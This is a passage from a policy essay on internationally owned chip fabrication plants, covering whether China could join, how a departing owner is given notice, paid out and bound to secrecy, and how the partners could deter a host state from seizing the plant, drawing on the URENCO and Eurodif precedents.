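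No government or researcher appears to have proposed a fab with China as an owner. Forethought's 2026 plan for a joint AI project would allow China to join, but that project would not own fabs. Belfield's plan for an American-led AI partnership puts agreements with adversaries in its final phase. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing had objected to the American controls. In December, Chinese experts called for an open and stable supply chain (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense*). Both were asking for trade rather than offering to share a plant.

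American law would make China's share hard to deliver. Another bill that Congress is attaching to the defence package would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. In the earlier cost example, a one-fifth share of the fab carries fixed costs of $1.2 billion a year, which China would owe even if Washington blocked every chip. The charter would need a rule that no owner pays for output that another member's government withholds.

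China's partners would worry about theft, given how much CXMT allegedly gained from Samsung's process. They could offer China a share of the output without letting its engineers into the plant, as France did with Eurodif's partners. But China could still use those chips while expanding its own industry, unless it also accepted limits on that industry.

For now, the toolmakers' governments would probably license only a fab shared among allies. Including China would make sense as part of a wider, mutually verifiable agreement on AI, which the two sides would have to negotiate first.

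### What happens when an owner leaves

#### Notice and secrecy

URENCO's governments can leave on a year's notice. A fab's owners would need longer to find another buyer for a departing member's chips. Three years' notice would be reasonable, with no departures during the first five years, while the owners are writing off the original machines. The departing state would go on paying and receiving chips until its notice period ended.

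When an owner gives notice that it is leaving, its engineers should lose access to process recipes that day, since they would otherwise have three years to collect what they wanted. After it left, the secrecy rules would still apply, and it could not use the shared process in a rival plant. Five years of protection might be enough for the recipes, but toolmakers would want their own secrets protected for as long as anyone used the machines.

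#### Repayment

The charter should specify how to value a departing owner's stake. If the owners write off a $28 billion fab evenly over five years, its book value after three years is $11.2 billion, and a 12% stake is worth about $1.3 billion before subtracting debts. After five years the stake has no book value, even though the fab may still be selling chips at a profit. An independent valuer should therefore estimate what the plant can still earn. The remaining owners could pay in instalments, so that a departure does not use up the money for the next node.

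To avoid a dispute as long as the one over Iran's loan, a fab's owners could have one international tribunal decide both what a departing state owes and what it should receive. A bank in a country with no stake in the fab could hold any disputed sum until the ruling.

#### Who keeps the plant

URENCO's founders did not decide in advance how to divide the venture if it ended. If all three governments agree to end their treaty, Article XVI requires them to negotiate a protocol that divides the assets and liabilities. Partners who have fallen out may not be able to agree on one, so a fab's charter should set the terms at the start. The host would keep the land and buildings and pay the others for their shares. The process owner would take back its recipes or license them to whoever ran the plant next. The machines could stay only if the toolmakers' governments approved the new owner.

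The host might also seize the plant. The IAEA group used "breakout" to describe a host country expelling the foreign staff and running a shared nuclear plant without international control. A host could gain a great deal by doing this with a centrifuge plant, but a seized fab would soon need spare parts, and its engineers would have no help from the process owner when yields fell. The supply treaty could commit the toolmakers' governments to cut off supplies to a seized plant, which would protect the partners better than anything Eurodif's shareholders had. This commitment would work best as a deterrent, because a fab that had gone without parts for a year or two might be worth very little by the time its owners got it back.
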